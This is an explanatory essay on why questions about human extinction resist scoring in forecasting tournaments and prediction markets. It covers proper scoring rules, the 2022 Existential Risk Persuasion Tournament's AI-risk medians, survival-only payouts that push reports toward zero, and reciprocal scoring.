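# Extinction questions that cannot be scored, and how forecasting tournaments' incentives affect the answers

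## How tournaments score forecasts, and why extinction questions resist scoring

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to future events, and organisers later grade those probabilities against what happened. The questions are deliberately narrow. For example, the question of whether the Assad regime would fall in 2013 had an answer by the first day of 2014. The organisers then *resolve* the question by declaring the answer yes or no, using criteria they published in advance, and calculate everyone's score.

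Questions about human extinction are hard to score this way. Everyone who answers a question about whether humanity will die out by 2100 may be dead before it resolves, and if humanity does die out, nobody will be left to resolve it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an organisation that studies forecasting methods, ran a large tournament that included such questions anyway. Two credible groups gave very different answers about artificial intelligence, and one possible reason is that the tournament's rewards influenced what people reported.

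The method owes its reputation to earlier tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored in the early 2010s. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team won them, partly by identifying the most accurate participants, the "superforecasters", and having them work together. On more than 400 questions over four years, his programme's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, a control group, and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. This record comes from questions that resolved quickly, about events that the question writers had judged between 10% and 90% likely beforehand, as Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) acknowledged in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They were replying to Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had accused the programme of pretending to measure extreme risks. They answered that it had never tried to, and conceded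 that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer.

### Why an honest forecast scores best

An obvious scoring rule can reward forecasters for claiming more certainty than they have. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurs. Reporting 70% earns 0.7 points if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry, for an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Reporting 100% earns 1 point if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, for a higher average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. The *Scores FAQ* from the forecasting site Metaculus illustrates the same problem with the roll of a die.

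A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that removes this temptation: under it, people get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Two such rules dominate the field, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give both. Write *f* for the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that actually occurred. Then:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − *f*)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

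Logarithmic score = ln(*f*), from 0 (best) to minus infinity (worst)

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and reports *p* has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 2(1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × 2*p*², which rearranges to 0.42 + 2(*p* − 0.7)². The 0.42 comes from the uncertainty of the weather and is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The second term is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at *p* = 0.7. Under the logarithmic score, the expected score is 0.7 ln(*p*) + 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). Its slope, 0.7/*p* − 0.3/(1 − *p*), is zero at *p* = 0.7, so the expected score is also best there.

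| Reported chance of rain (true belief 70%) | Naive score (higher is better) | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.50 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.60 | minus infinity |

The two rules diverge at very low probabilities, where extinction forecasts tend to fall. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability takes a Brier penalty of 2 if it happens, and can recover from that over later questions. Under the logarithmic rule the penalty is infinite, so recovery is impossible. Karger and colleagues recommended logarithmic rules for existential risk for this reason.

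Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 3% chance but writes 0.38%. Under the Brier rule, this raises the expected penalty by 2 × (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0014 points. Writing 90% for rain when they believe 70% raises it by 0.08, nearly sixty times as much. So even when organisers can score a question, the Brier rule gives forecasters very little incentive to write 3% rather than 0.38%. The logarithmic rule does better, adding about 0.036 points for the same understatement, compared with 0.15 for the rain forecast.

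That 0.036 penalty for writing too low a number comes entirely from the case in which the event happens. In that case, the forecaster who wrote 0.38% scores about 2.07 points worse than one who wrote 3%. If the event does not happen, the lower forecast scores about 0.03 points better. For extinction, no one would be left to apply the penalty if the event happened.

Some scholars would have scoring rules penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because they consider missing a real threat the worse mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock disagreed because they wanted forecasters to report what they believe, and policy-makers to add their own caution afterwards.

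### Three ways to lose the score

Questions about counterfactuals never resolve. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) wanted forecasts of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Forecasting the effect of a mask mandate requires estimating deaths if the government imposes it immediately and deaths if it does not, with everything else equal, but at most one of those numbers can ever be observed.

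Rising deaths build support for mask mandates, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could still reasonably predict more deaths if a mandate passes than if it doesn't. If organisers waited to see whether the government brought in a mandate and then scored whichever forecast applied, the difference between the two forecasts would therefore reveal little about the mandate's effect. So the researchers asked about immediate implementation, which isolates the policy's effect but also guarantees that nobody will ever observe the answer. Without an outcome, organisers cannot reward any forecast, high or low. Forecasters have little reason to work hard on the question, but the scoring doesn't push them in a particular direction either.

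Long-run questions do resolve, but too late to be useful for scoring. *Reciprocal Scoring* gives the example of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. On Metaculus, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) is due to resolve on 2 January 2100. About 1,800 people have forecast on it, few of whom can expect to see the result, and their combined estimate is 1%.

Delay alone weakens a forecaster's incentive but does not favour one answer over another. For a question about the average global temperature in 2100, an organiser could put the prize money in trust and pay it to the forecasters' grandchildren, whether the outcome was hot or mild. A forecaster who values that distant payment at a hundredth of its face value should discount it equally for both outcomes. Multiplying both halves of the rain calculation by one hundredth leaves the best report at 70%.

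Extinction questions have a further defect that waiting cannot fix. In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that speculative markets have trouble forecasting the end of the world because "no one is left afterward to collect on bets". Organisers can reward forecasters who gave low probabilities if humanity survives, but they cannot reward those who gave high ones if it goes extinct.

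Suppose the organiser in the rain example grades forecasts only on dry days. For a forecaster who is 70% sure of rain, the expected Brier penalty is then 0.3 × 2*p*², which is smallest when *p* is zero. That forecaster does best by reporting 0%, and so does one who is 99% sure. The same formula is no longer proper, because the argument for honesty relied on counting both outcomes.

This problem is separate from delay. Organisers could score a question about extinction by 2030 in January 2031, well within most forecasters' lifetimes, but they could only ever resolve it as "no". A question about extinction by 2100 has both problems.

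Bryan Caplan, another economist, met a version of the problem in a real bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2017) that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, not only from Yudkowsky's scenario. If the world ends, Caplan cannot collect, whatever the cause. His terms therefore did not depend on the difference between "AI destroys the world" and "something destroys the world", which matters a great deal when estimating a probability.

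Some organisers do not score extinction questions at all. In July 2022 the forecasting site Good Judgment Open posted *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022) with a notice that it might evaluate the forecasts in future years but would not score them. It closed the question three months later.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI took a different approach in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June through October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields relevant to existential risk, such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. A summary that Rose Hadshar co-wrote with FRI reverses those two figures, which cannot be right because its own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

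Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and writing up their reasons. The organisers offered money for persuading others as well as for accuracy. They could not wait for the outcomes of the long-run questions, so on those they paid participants for accurately predicting one another's forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring.

The tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, so a few thousand people could survive a "yes", though they would probably not claim their prizes. The organisers also asked about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which would leave many potential claimants alive. The medians for AI below come from Hadshar's summary, where "domain experts" means the AI specialists, 29 or 30 of whom answered. The medians for extinction from any cause come from the Forecasting Research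 Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and cover experts from all the fields.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100, any cause | 1% | 6% |

For AI extinction by 2100, the experts' median is almost eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is larger for 2030, though it is doubtful how finely anyone can judge a probability as low as one in a million. Metaculus would not accept a forecast that low, because it limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

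The questions that have resolved so far give little guidance about whether to believe superforecasters or experts on the questions that cannot be scored. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes. Superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate overall, although the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more. Individuals' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

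An *incentive artifact* is a shift in reported probabilities caused by the reward scheme rather than by what forecasters believe. Such an artifact might have produced the low estimates in the XPT, a false appearance of agreement, or the gap between superforecasters and experts. Each possibility needs different evidence. Rewards that arrive only if humanity survives would push estimates down, and paying forecasters to predict other people's forecasts might draw estimates together. But if everyone faces the same scheme and responds to it in the same way, both groups should shift and remain, by some measure, about as far apart as before. Incentives could explain the gap only if they affected superforecasters and experts differently.

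The lack of scoring may well have distorted the forecasts, and not necessarily by making superforecasters' estimates too low. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views as the risk of "embarrassing accuracy feedback" receded. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. If this explanation is right, the lack of scoring allowed the high estimates to rise further.

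## Payment that arrives only if humanity survives, or arrives too late to matter

A prize for forecasting extinction can be paid only if humanity survives, so in theory forecasters do best by reporting a probability of zero, whatever they believe. The same would be true of rain forecasts graded only on dry days. In practice, the prizes are often so small that a mild preference for honesty outweighs them.

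### The best report when only survivors collect

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is *p* and reports *q*. The organiser promises a fixed amount *A* minus a Brier penalty, which is *B* times the squared error. If humanity survives, the error is *q* and the payment is *A* − *Bq*². If humanity goes extinct, the forecaster gets nothing. The expected reward is

(1 − *p*)(*A* − *Bq*²)

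The belief *p* appears only in the first factor, which the forecaster's report cannot change. The second factor is greatest at *q* = 0. So for every *p* below 1 the best report is zero, and the organiser learns nothing from it.

Under the logarithmic score, the payment after survival becomes *A* + *B* ln(1 − *q*), which is also greatest at *q* = 0. The score's infinite penalty for a mistaken 0% makes no difference, because it would apply only after extinction. Every other proper scoring rule has the same problem, because a lower forecast never scores worse when the event doesn't happen.

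Money might keep some value after the event. Let *v* be the fraction it keeps, so that *v* = 1 means a dollar is worth as much after a "yes" as after a "no". The expected reward is then

*pv*[*A* − *B*(1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)(*A* − *Bq*²)

Its slope is zero when *pv*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*, which gives the best report:

*q* = *pv* / (*pv* + 1 − *p*)

The logarithmic score leads to the same formula. In terms of odds, the forecaster does best by reporting the odds they believe in multiplied by *v*.

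| Fraction of value money keeps (*v*) | Best report for a belief of 3% | Best report for a belief of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 33% |
| about 0.12 | 0.38% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

*v* depends on whether the forecaster outlives the event, whether the organiser is still there to pay, and what money can buy afterwards, so it varies from person to person. An Australian who commented on the LessWrong post *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* expected Australia to come through a nuclear war better than almost anywhere else. The commenter reasoned that a winning bet on nuclear war should therefore be worth more to an Australian, though less so if it pays in US dollars.

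*v* also varies with the question. Under the XPT's definition of extinction, fewer than 5,000 of about 8 billion people would survive, so a forecaster's chance of being one of them is below one in a million. A catastrophe that killed 15% of humanity but left the financial system working would give a *v* of about 0.85, and a forecaster who put its probability at 12% would do best to report about 10.4%.

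With a *v* of 0.12, the formula turns the XPT experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 (3%) into the superforecasters' median (0.38%). A reward scheme of this kind could therefore produce a gap of that size, but the match is not evidence that one did. FRI paid for its long-run questions in another way, and some value of *v* would reproduce any gap in which the superforecasters are lower.

The other XPT medians fit the idea poorly. Suppose the superforecasters privately agreed with the experts but shaded their reports as the formula recommends, while the experts reported honestly. For AI catastrophe by 2100 (experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13%), the gap would require a *v* of about 0.16. That is barely higher than the figure for extinction by 2100, even though most people would live through many of the catastrophes the question covers. For AI extinction by 2030 (experts 0.02%, superforecasters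 0.0001%), the gap would require a *v* of about 0.005, and there is no obvious reason why money should be so much less useful after an extinction in 2030 than after a later one.

### A share that pays out at the end of the world

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. A trader who thinks the event has a 30% chance of happening gains on average by buying below 30 cents and selling above it, so people read the price as a probability. This doesn't work for a share that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct, because nobody would be alive to spend the dollar. The share is worth nothing to someone who plans to hold it until it pays, even if they are certain that extinction will happen. A "No" share, which pays $1 if humanity survives, pays out in every case where anyone is alive to collect.

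*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* explains that if extinction would cancel a bet on any other event, a trader should value the bet at the probability of that event *given that humanity survives*. The correction is usually small. For a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which might slow AI development and so reduce the risk from AI, the post's rough figures raise the fair price from 9 cents to 9.27 cents. A bet on extinction itself is worth nothing, because the probability of extinction given survival is zero. The post suggests that this is a large part of why the big real-money markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, offer no question on whether humanity will go extinct.

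A hopeless claim can still trade well above zero, because betting against it ties up money. Polymarket's market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 is a useful example, since few people can have bought "Yes" expecting to collect. It was trading at around 3% when Eric Neyman (2025) attributed the price to the value of having cash free for other bets, in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* He compared it with the 2024 US election. As late as June of that year, Polymarket priced the Democrats' chance of winning Kentucky at 6.5%, when the real chance was more like 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe annualised return of 16% to keep their cash available. Bettors put $3.3 million into the 2025 market over the year, most of it on "No", according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

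Over longer periods this effect can outweigh everything else. A trader who wants 5.5% a year will pay 85 cents for a dollar due in three years, but only 2 cents for a dollar due in 73 years. On a platform that pays no interest on stakes, that trader would not bet against "extinct by 2030" until its price rose above 15 cents, or against "extinct by 2100" until its price rose above 98 cents. Caplan wrote on Econlib that he regarded his own end-of-the-world bet as mainly a bet on interest rates.

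If holding "Yes" to the end is pointless, the reason to buy it is to sell it later. Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return* quotes Neyman's explanation that "Yes" buyers are betting that other traders will run short of cash and pay a premium to get out of their "No" positions. The gambling-news site InGame described a case from 2026 in which someone opened a second market on whether the price of "Yes" on Christ's return before 2027 would be above 5 cents at a set time on 17 February. People then began buying "Yes" in the original market, and its price rose from about 2.5 cents to 4.7. The second market attracted more than $665,000 in trades. Polymarket announced on X that the odds had nearly doubled, although traders' beliefs about the Second Coming had presumably not changed.

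Markets usually correct errors by taking money from the people who make them. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* points out that this works in only one direction for existential risks. Traders who overestimate such risks and keep betting on them gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate them lose nothing until a disaster happens, and perhaps not even then. Over many years, people with low estimates would therefore hold a growing share of the money that sets prices, even if nobody misreported anything.

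### How Metaculus and Manifold handle the problem

On Manifold, a prediction site where users trade mainly in a play currency called mana, a market on extinction before 2030 resolves "No" if at least one human is alive on 1 January 2030. The written rule doesn't say when it resolves "Yes". When a user pointed this out, the market's creator, jack, replied that the omission was a joke. The market should resolve "Yes" if no humans are alive, but jack could not promise that anyone would be able to arrange it. "Yes" holders might still collect if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, since the rules count only biological humans. jack also wrote that the incentives that normally make markets accurate "turn into a negative" on existential risk.

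Another market, Manifold's *Will climate change wipe out humanity by 2100?*, leaves a "Yes" resolution to any intelligent non-human beings that come after us. It stood at 4% in 2025. A trader who thought that far too high could buy "No" at 96 and receive 100 in 2100, a return of about 0.05% a year, which gave traders little reason to correct the price.

Yudkowsky thinks that in most cases where AI kills more than 5% of humans, it kills everyone. He therefore argued that traders in Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* should price only the case in which AI kills half a billion people and Manifold can still settle its markets. Someone who shares his views could, without contradiction, price this market low and still expect AI to kill everyone.

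The pseudonymous Manifold user Scrooge McDuck wrote in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls". "Yes" holders can win mana only if they are dead, and "No" holders can earn more elsewhere. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called them "mana-weighted polls". A poll can still be informative, but its answers are not more credible because people staked something on them. A commenter writing on Manifold's behalf on the blog Astral Codex Ten acknowledged that long-run markets in general can be inaccurate because few people want to lock up money for ten years, and mentioned loans to traders as a possible fix. Loans would help "No" buyers, but "Yes" holders would still be unable to collect if they were right.

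Metaculus forecasters receive points and don't stake money. The site's Baseline score is a logarithmic score rescaled so that a forecast of 50% earns zero and a perfect forecast earns 100. If Metaculus used this score for an extinction question, a forecast of 3% would earn about 95.6 points after survival, and a forecast of 0.1%, the lowest it accepts, would earn about 99.9. After extinction, the scores would be about −406 and −897. Someone who believed the risk was 3% and expected to be scored after either outcome would average about 81 points for the honest forecast and 70 for the minimum. If only survival is scored, the minimum earns about 4 points more than the honest forecast.

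One Metaculus user wrote, half-jokingly, that the best strategy on the site's question about extinction by 2100 is to give the lowest possible probability, because after extinction "no one will be interested in the outcome". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quoted the remark, suspected that some forecasters took such advice seriously, and urged readers not to defer blindly to Metaculus on these questions.

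These were the estimates on both sites in 2025. The Metaculus figures are from October and November. The second row comes from lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, which uses the same population threshold as the XPT.

| Event | Site | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction before 2100, any cause | Metaculus | 1% |
| AI reduces humanity below 5,000 before 2100 | Metaculus | 2% |
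| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | Metaculus | 35% |
| AI kills more than 5% of humans within three months, before 2030 | Manifold | 5% |
| Climate change wipes out humanity by 2100 | Manifold | 4% |

The estimates are hard to reconcile. Manifold's estimate for climate change alone is four times Metaculus's estimate for all causes combined. Metaculus's estimate is also higher for the AI question than for the all-cause question. Both Metaculus estimates could be right, since a few thousand people could survive the event in the AI question but not the one in the all-cause question, but it would be odd for such cases to make up half the AI question's probability. Only 76 people had answered the AI question, compared with about 1,700 for the all-cause question, so the two groups may just disagree.

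### A reward in 2100 is too remote to matter much

Commenters on the same forum post disputed whether anyone would lower a forecast to win points in 2100. One thought it virtually certain that by then the user would be dead, Metaculus would be gone, or the points would have stopped mattering. Another estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus would still exist, a 1% chance that the user would be alive, and a 15% chance that the user would still care, which multiply to roughly one in 10,000. A third objected that these chances are linked, since a future in which today's users live past 100 may be unusual in other ways.

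Delay does not change which report earns the most, but it shrinks the gain from giving it. Suppose the forecaster dislikes misreporting, and the discomfort grows with the squared distance between report and belief, *H*(*q* − *p*)². Suppose also that delay reduces the reward to a fraction *d* of its face value. The forecaster now maximises

*d*(1 − *p*)(*A* − *Bq*²) − *H*(*q* − *p*)²

and the best report is

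*q* = *Hp* / [*H* + *dB*(1 − *p*)]

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is 3% and only weakly dislikes misreporting, with *H* a hundredth of *B*. If the reward arrives promptly (*d* = 1), their best report is about 0.03%, far below what they believe. If they value the reward at one ten-thousandth of its face value (*d* = 0.0001), their best report is 2.97%, which is almost perfectly honest.

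The questions most exposed to this distortion have near deadlines and rewards that people want. A real prize for forecasting extinction by 2030, payable in January 2031, would tempt forecasters to understate the risk much more than Metaculus points in 2100 would. The commenter who dismissed the worry about 2100 conceded that it might matter somewhat over shorter periods, but was unsure whether to discuss it, since publicising the strategy might encourage people to use it.

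### Scores barely change near zero

Even when payment is prompt, a forecaster's answer may change it too little to notice. Suppose an organiser pays $1,000 for a perfect Brier score and nothing for the worst score. If only survivors collect, a forecaster who believes 3% gains 87 cents on average by reporting zero instead of 3%. If both outcomes count, the same forecaster loses 69 cents on average by reporting 0.38%. Incentives this weak will rarely lead anyone to lie, but they also offer little reward for careful thought.

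The Brier score has this weakness because it measures absolute distance. According to *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025), a forecast that is 10 percentage points too high adds 0.01 to the expected penalty on the 0-to-1 version of the score, whether the true probability is 3% or 50%. For rare events, the ratio between two forecasts usually matters more, since a 3% risk justifies roughly eight times as much spending on prevention as a 0.38% risk.

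Earthquake forecasters face the same difficulty with events that do resolve. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) tested scoring rules on an event with a true probability of 0.1%, chosen to match the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. They point out that under the Brier rule, a forecast of zero gets a better average score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. Likewise, if the true risk of extinction from AI were 1%, someone who forecast 0% would expect a better Brier score than someone who gave the experts' 3%.

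The meteorological forecaster Stephen Jewson, in *The problem with the Brier score*, thought this was reason enough to abandon the Brier score. In his example, an event happens one time in ten, and a forecaster who always says 0% gets a better average score than one who always says 25%. Jewson considers the first forecast a disaster, because every occurrence refutes it completely, and the second not so bad. His example shows that when everyone is wrong, the Brier score can rank a reckless underestimate above a moderate overestimate. It does not show that the score rewards dishonesty, since an honest and correct forecast of 10% would beat both.

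Serafini and colleagues note the complaint that scores like the logarithmic one have no lower limit, so a few surprising events can dominate a ranking. They think the choice of score should depend on how the forecasts are used. The logarithmic score may be better where people rely on forecasts to trigger alarms, because overconfidence there can lead to deaths.

The choice of scoring rule could decide which XPT group looked better. On average, a forecast of 0.38% scores better than one of 3% under the Brier rule whenever the true probability is below 1.69%, the midpoint between them. Under the logarithmic rule, the threshold is about 1.27%. If the true probability lay between those two thresholds, the 0.38% forecast would score better on average under the Brier rule, and the 3% forecast would score better under the logarithmic rule.

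Telling the groups apart would also take many questions. Serafini and colleagues give formulas for the average and the spread of the difference between two forecasters' scores. Suppose the true probability is 3% on every question in a long series, and one forecaster always says 3% while another always says 0.38%. The better forecaster's lead would reach twice its standard error after roughly 390 independent questions under the logarithmic rule, or 680 under the Brier rule. Extinction by 2100 is a single question. If humanity survives, that outcome will favour 0.38% over 3% by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03, which should barely change the view of anyone who has not already made up their mind.

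Karger and colleagues considered such small probabilities in their 2022 proposal. People tend to give tiny risks too much weight when a question draws attention to them, and otherwise to ignore them. Besides the switch to logarithmic scores, Karger and colleagues suggested asking forecasters to break a disaster into a chain of conditional steps, so that they don't have to estimate a number like 0.01% directly. They also wanted forecasters to use simulated worlds to practice judging probabilities below 1%.

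Logarithmic scoring should help with rare events that leave people alive to score the forecasts, but it would make the problem worse on a question that pays only survivors. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who honestly reports 3% on such a question loses about 0.03 points on average compared with reporting zero. Under the Brier rule, the loss is 0.0017 points. Because the two scales differ, each loss can be compared with the average loss from claiming a 90% chance of rain when one believes it is 70%. The loss from honestly reporting 3% is about a fifth of the rain loss under the logarithmic rule and about a fiftieth under the Brier rule.

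### Heavier penalties for underestimates

Some scholars want scoring rules to punish underestimates of existential risk more heavily, which would bias forecasts in the opposite direction from a survival-contingent payment. If the organiser multiplies the penalty by a weight *w* when a question resolves "yes", the forecaster does best by multiplying the odds they believe in by *w*. With a weight of 10, someone who believes the probability is 3% should report about 24%.

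An organiser who knew *v*, the fraction of its value that money keeps after a catastrophe, could in principle correct the distortion by scaling up the "yes" penalties. If *v* were one eighth, multiplying them by eight would restore the incentive to report honestly. But the organiser does not know *v*, and it differs between forecasters. For extinction, *v* is practically zero, so no multiplier would restore that incentive.

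The scholars worry about missed threats, not about money losing its value. Karger and colleagues objected that skewed rules would confuse and exasperate forecasters and damage the field's credibility. They argued that if policy-makers ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate the policy-makers and leave the forecasts alone. This seems right to the extent that policy-makers can weigh the two kinds of error themselves. They can take an honest forecast of 3% and decide to treat a missed threat as ten times worse than a false alarm. But if they see a forecast of 24% made under a skewed rule, they cannot tell whether the forecaster believes 24% and ignored the rule, or believes 3% and followed it.

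Karger and colleagues also predicted that people who see a threat as imminent would be the most willing to overestimate it, to deny that the overestimate was strategic, and to support skewed rules. They offered this as a hypothesis to test. It suggests that forecasters may have reasons to report numbers that are too high as well as too low.

### Forecasters who want something other than the payment

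The derivation assumes a forecaster who cares only about the reward. Forecasts on Metaculus are some evidence against that. The combined estimate on jzima's extinction question is a median, and in late 2025 it was ten times the lowest forecast the site accepts. So roughly half or more of the forecasters were well above the number that would earn them the most points. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives an earlier combined estimate of 0.3%, which is still three times the minimum. Some people may have lowered their forecasts to win points, but most did not go as low as they could.

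A less reassuring comparison in the same post concerns the chance that the world's population falls by more than 95% by 2100. The ordinary median on a set of Metaculus questions implied a 12.16% chance, while an estimate that gives more weight to forecasters with good track records implied 3.66%. The better forecasters may know something the others don't, but they may also be the people who pay most attention to how the site awards points. The two numbers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

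Some forecasters have a stake in the answer itself. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* argued that people already have a very strong incentive to be accurate about extinction, because accurate information might help prevent it. That may be true of humanity as a whole, but one forecaster among 1,700 has little influence on the total. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) is about experts who care about both their pay and the decisions that follow from their forecasts. An expert who thinks a high number would prompt governments to act has a reason to exaggerate, and a payment worth 87 cents is too small to outweigh it.

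An organiser can also remove the distortion by paying everyone a flat fee. The fee does not depend on *q*, so no report earns more than any other, even if extinction would make the money worthless. A forecaster with even a slight preference for honesty then does best by reporting what they believe. But a flat fee gives forecasters no financial reason to spend a month on the question rather than ten seconds.

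## How reciprocal scoring pays forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward effort, which a flat fee doesn't, without waiting for the outcome. The organiser asks forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say, and pays them for getting close. Payment arrives within days and doesn't depend on whether humanity survives, so a forecast of zero has no special advantage. Forecasters do best by giving the number they expect from one another, which may be too high or too low.

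### The procedure and its ancestor

Karger and colleagues, who named the method in a 2021 paper, recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into groups that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, called the *reference panel*. The prize falls in proportion to the squared distance between the prediction and that median, so a forecaster who misses by 4 percentage points loses four times as much as one who misses by 2.

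For very small probabilities, the sums at stake are as trivial as under the Brier score. To make the prize matter in this range, an organiser would have to measure the distance between forecasts on another scale, such as the logarithm of the odds.

The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, in a passage that Chicago Booth's *Keynes’s ‘Beauty Contest’* reprints. Keynes compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition to pick the six prettiest faces from 100 photographs, where the prize goes to the entrant whose choices come closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores their own taste and picks the faces they expect others to pick, knowing that the others are doing the same. Keynes, who meant the comparison as a criticism of investors, described this as "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Reciprocal scoring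 deliberately sets up the same contest among people chosen for their accuracy, in the hope that the best guess at what the others will answer is the right answer.

A similar, more recent example is the ESP game, which collected labels for more than 100 million images online. Two players see the same picture and score points when they type the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, point out that a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know what a woodcock is. The answer is correct but omits the player's more specific knowledge.

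### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They cannot communicate, and each wins a large prize only if all three give the same number.

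If all three answer 500 million, they are in equilibrium, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The same is true if all three answer 100 million, or 0. The organiser does not know what serious modelling would show, so they cannot tell a good equilibrium from a bad one by looking at the answers.

Two assumptions remove the bad equilibria. The first is that Anna always does the work, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the tournament does. The second is that everyone believes anyone who does the work will arrive at the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by answering 500 million, so they do the work too if the prize is worth the effort.

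Anna has this power because forecasters in the example are paid only if they all agree. In the working version of the method, they are paid for being close to a median. If eleven members of a twelve-person panel write 0 and Anna writes 500 million, the median is 0, and anyone who matches Anna loses money. Karger and colleagues note that one Anna would be enough even among a million forecasters. That is true when the prize requires unanimity, but moving a median would take about half the panel being like Anna.

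The two XPT groups remained far apart on AI extinction, so it is also difficult to believe that hard work leads everyone to the same number there. Forecasters who know this cannot assume that their own careful answer will match the panel's.

### If everyone cares a little about the truth

The formal model in the 2021 paper does not rely on one conscientious person. Every forecaster cares about the truth to some degree. Each chooses an amount of effort *e*, which costs *C*(*e*), and receives a piece of evidence about the true value θ. The evidence is right on average, and its variance is 1/*e*, so more effort buys more precise evidence. The forecaster then submits a forecast *f*. Their utility is

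−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*)

where *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about being right for its own sake, and π is the strength of the prize for matching others. (The model uses the average for simplicity, while the real scheme uses the median.) Setting the slope to zero gives the best forecast:

*f* = (α × best estimate of θ + π × best estimate of *f̄*) / (α + π)

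The 2021 paper leaves out the division by α + π, which Karger and colleagues restored in their 2022 proposal. Without it, a forecaster with α and π both equal to 1 who put the truth at 3% and expected others to average 3% would report 6%. The division makes the forecast a weighted average, so a forecaster who puts the truth at 3%, expects others to average 1%, and cares three times as much about matching others as about the truth should report 1.5%.

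In the model, forecasters still do best to report honestly if the others do, because their estimates of θ and *f̄* are equal. They begin by regarding every value of θ as equally plausible, and each learns only their own piece of evidence, so that evidence is their best estimate of θ. The errors in the others' honest reports cancel out in the average, so the same evidence is also their best estimate of *f̄*. The weighted average of the two estimates therefore equals that evidence, however large the prize.

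Forecasters must care at least a little about the truth, or everyone writing 0 would be an equilibrium again. With α = 1 and π = 9, a forecaster whose evidence points to 500 million deaths and who expects everyone else to write 0 should report 50 million. If the others reason the same way, the forecaster should expect an average of about 50 million and report 95 million. Each further round of this reasoning moves the answer slowly toward 500 million. It is about 205 million after five rounds and about 326 million after ten. Forecasters who stop early will report numbers too close to what they first assumed the crowd would say.

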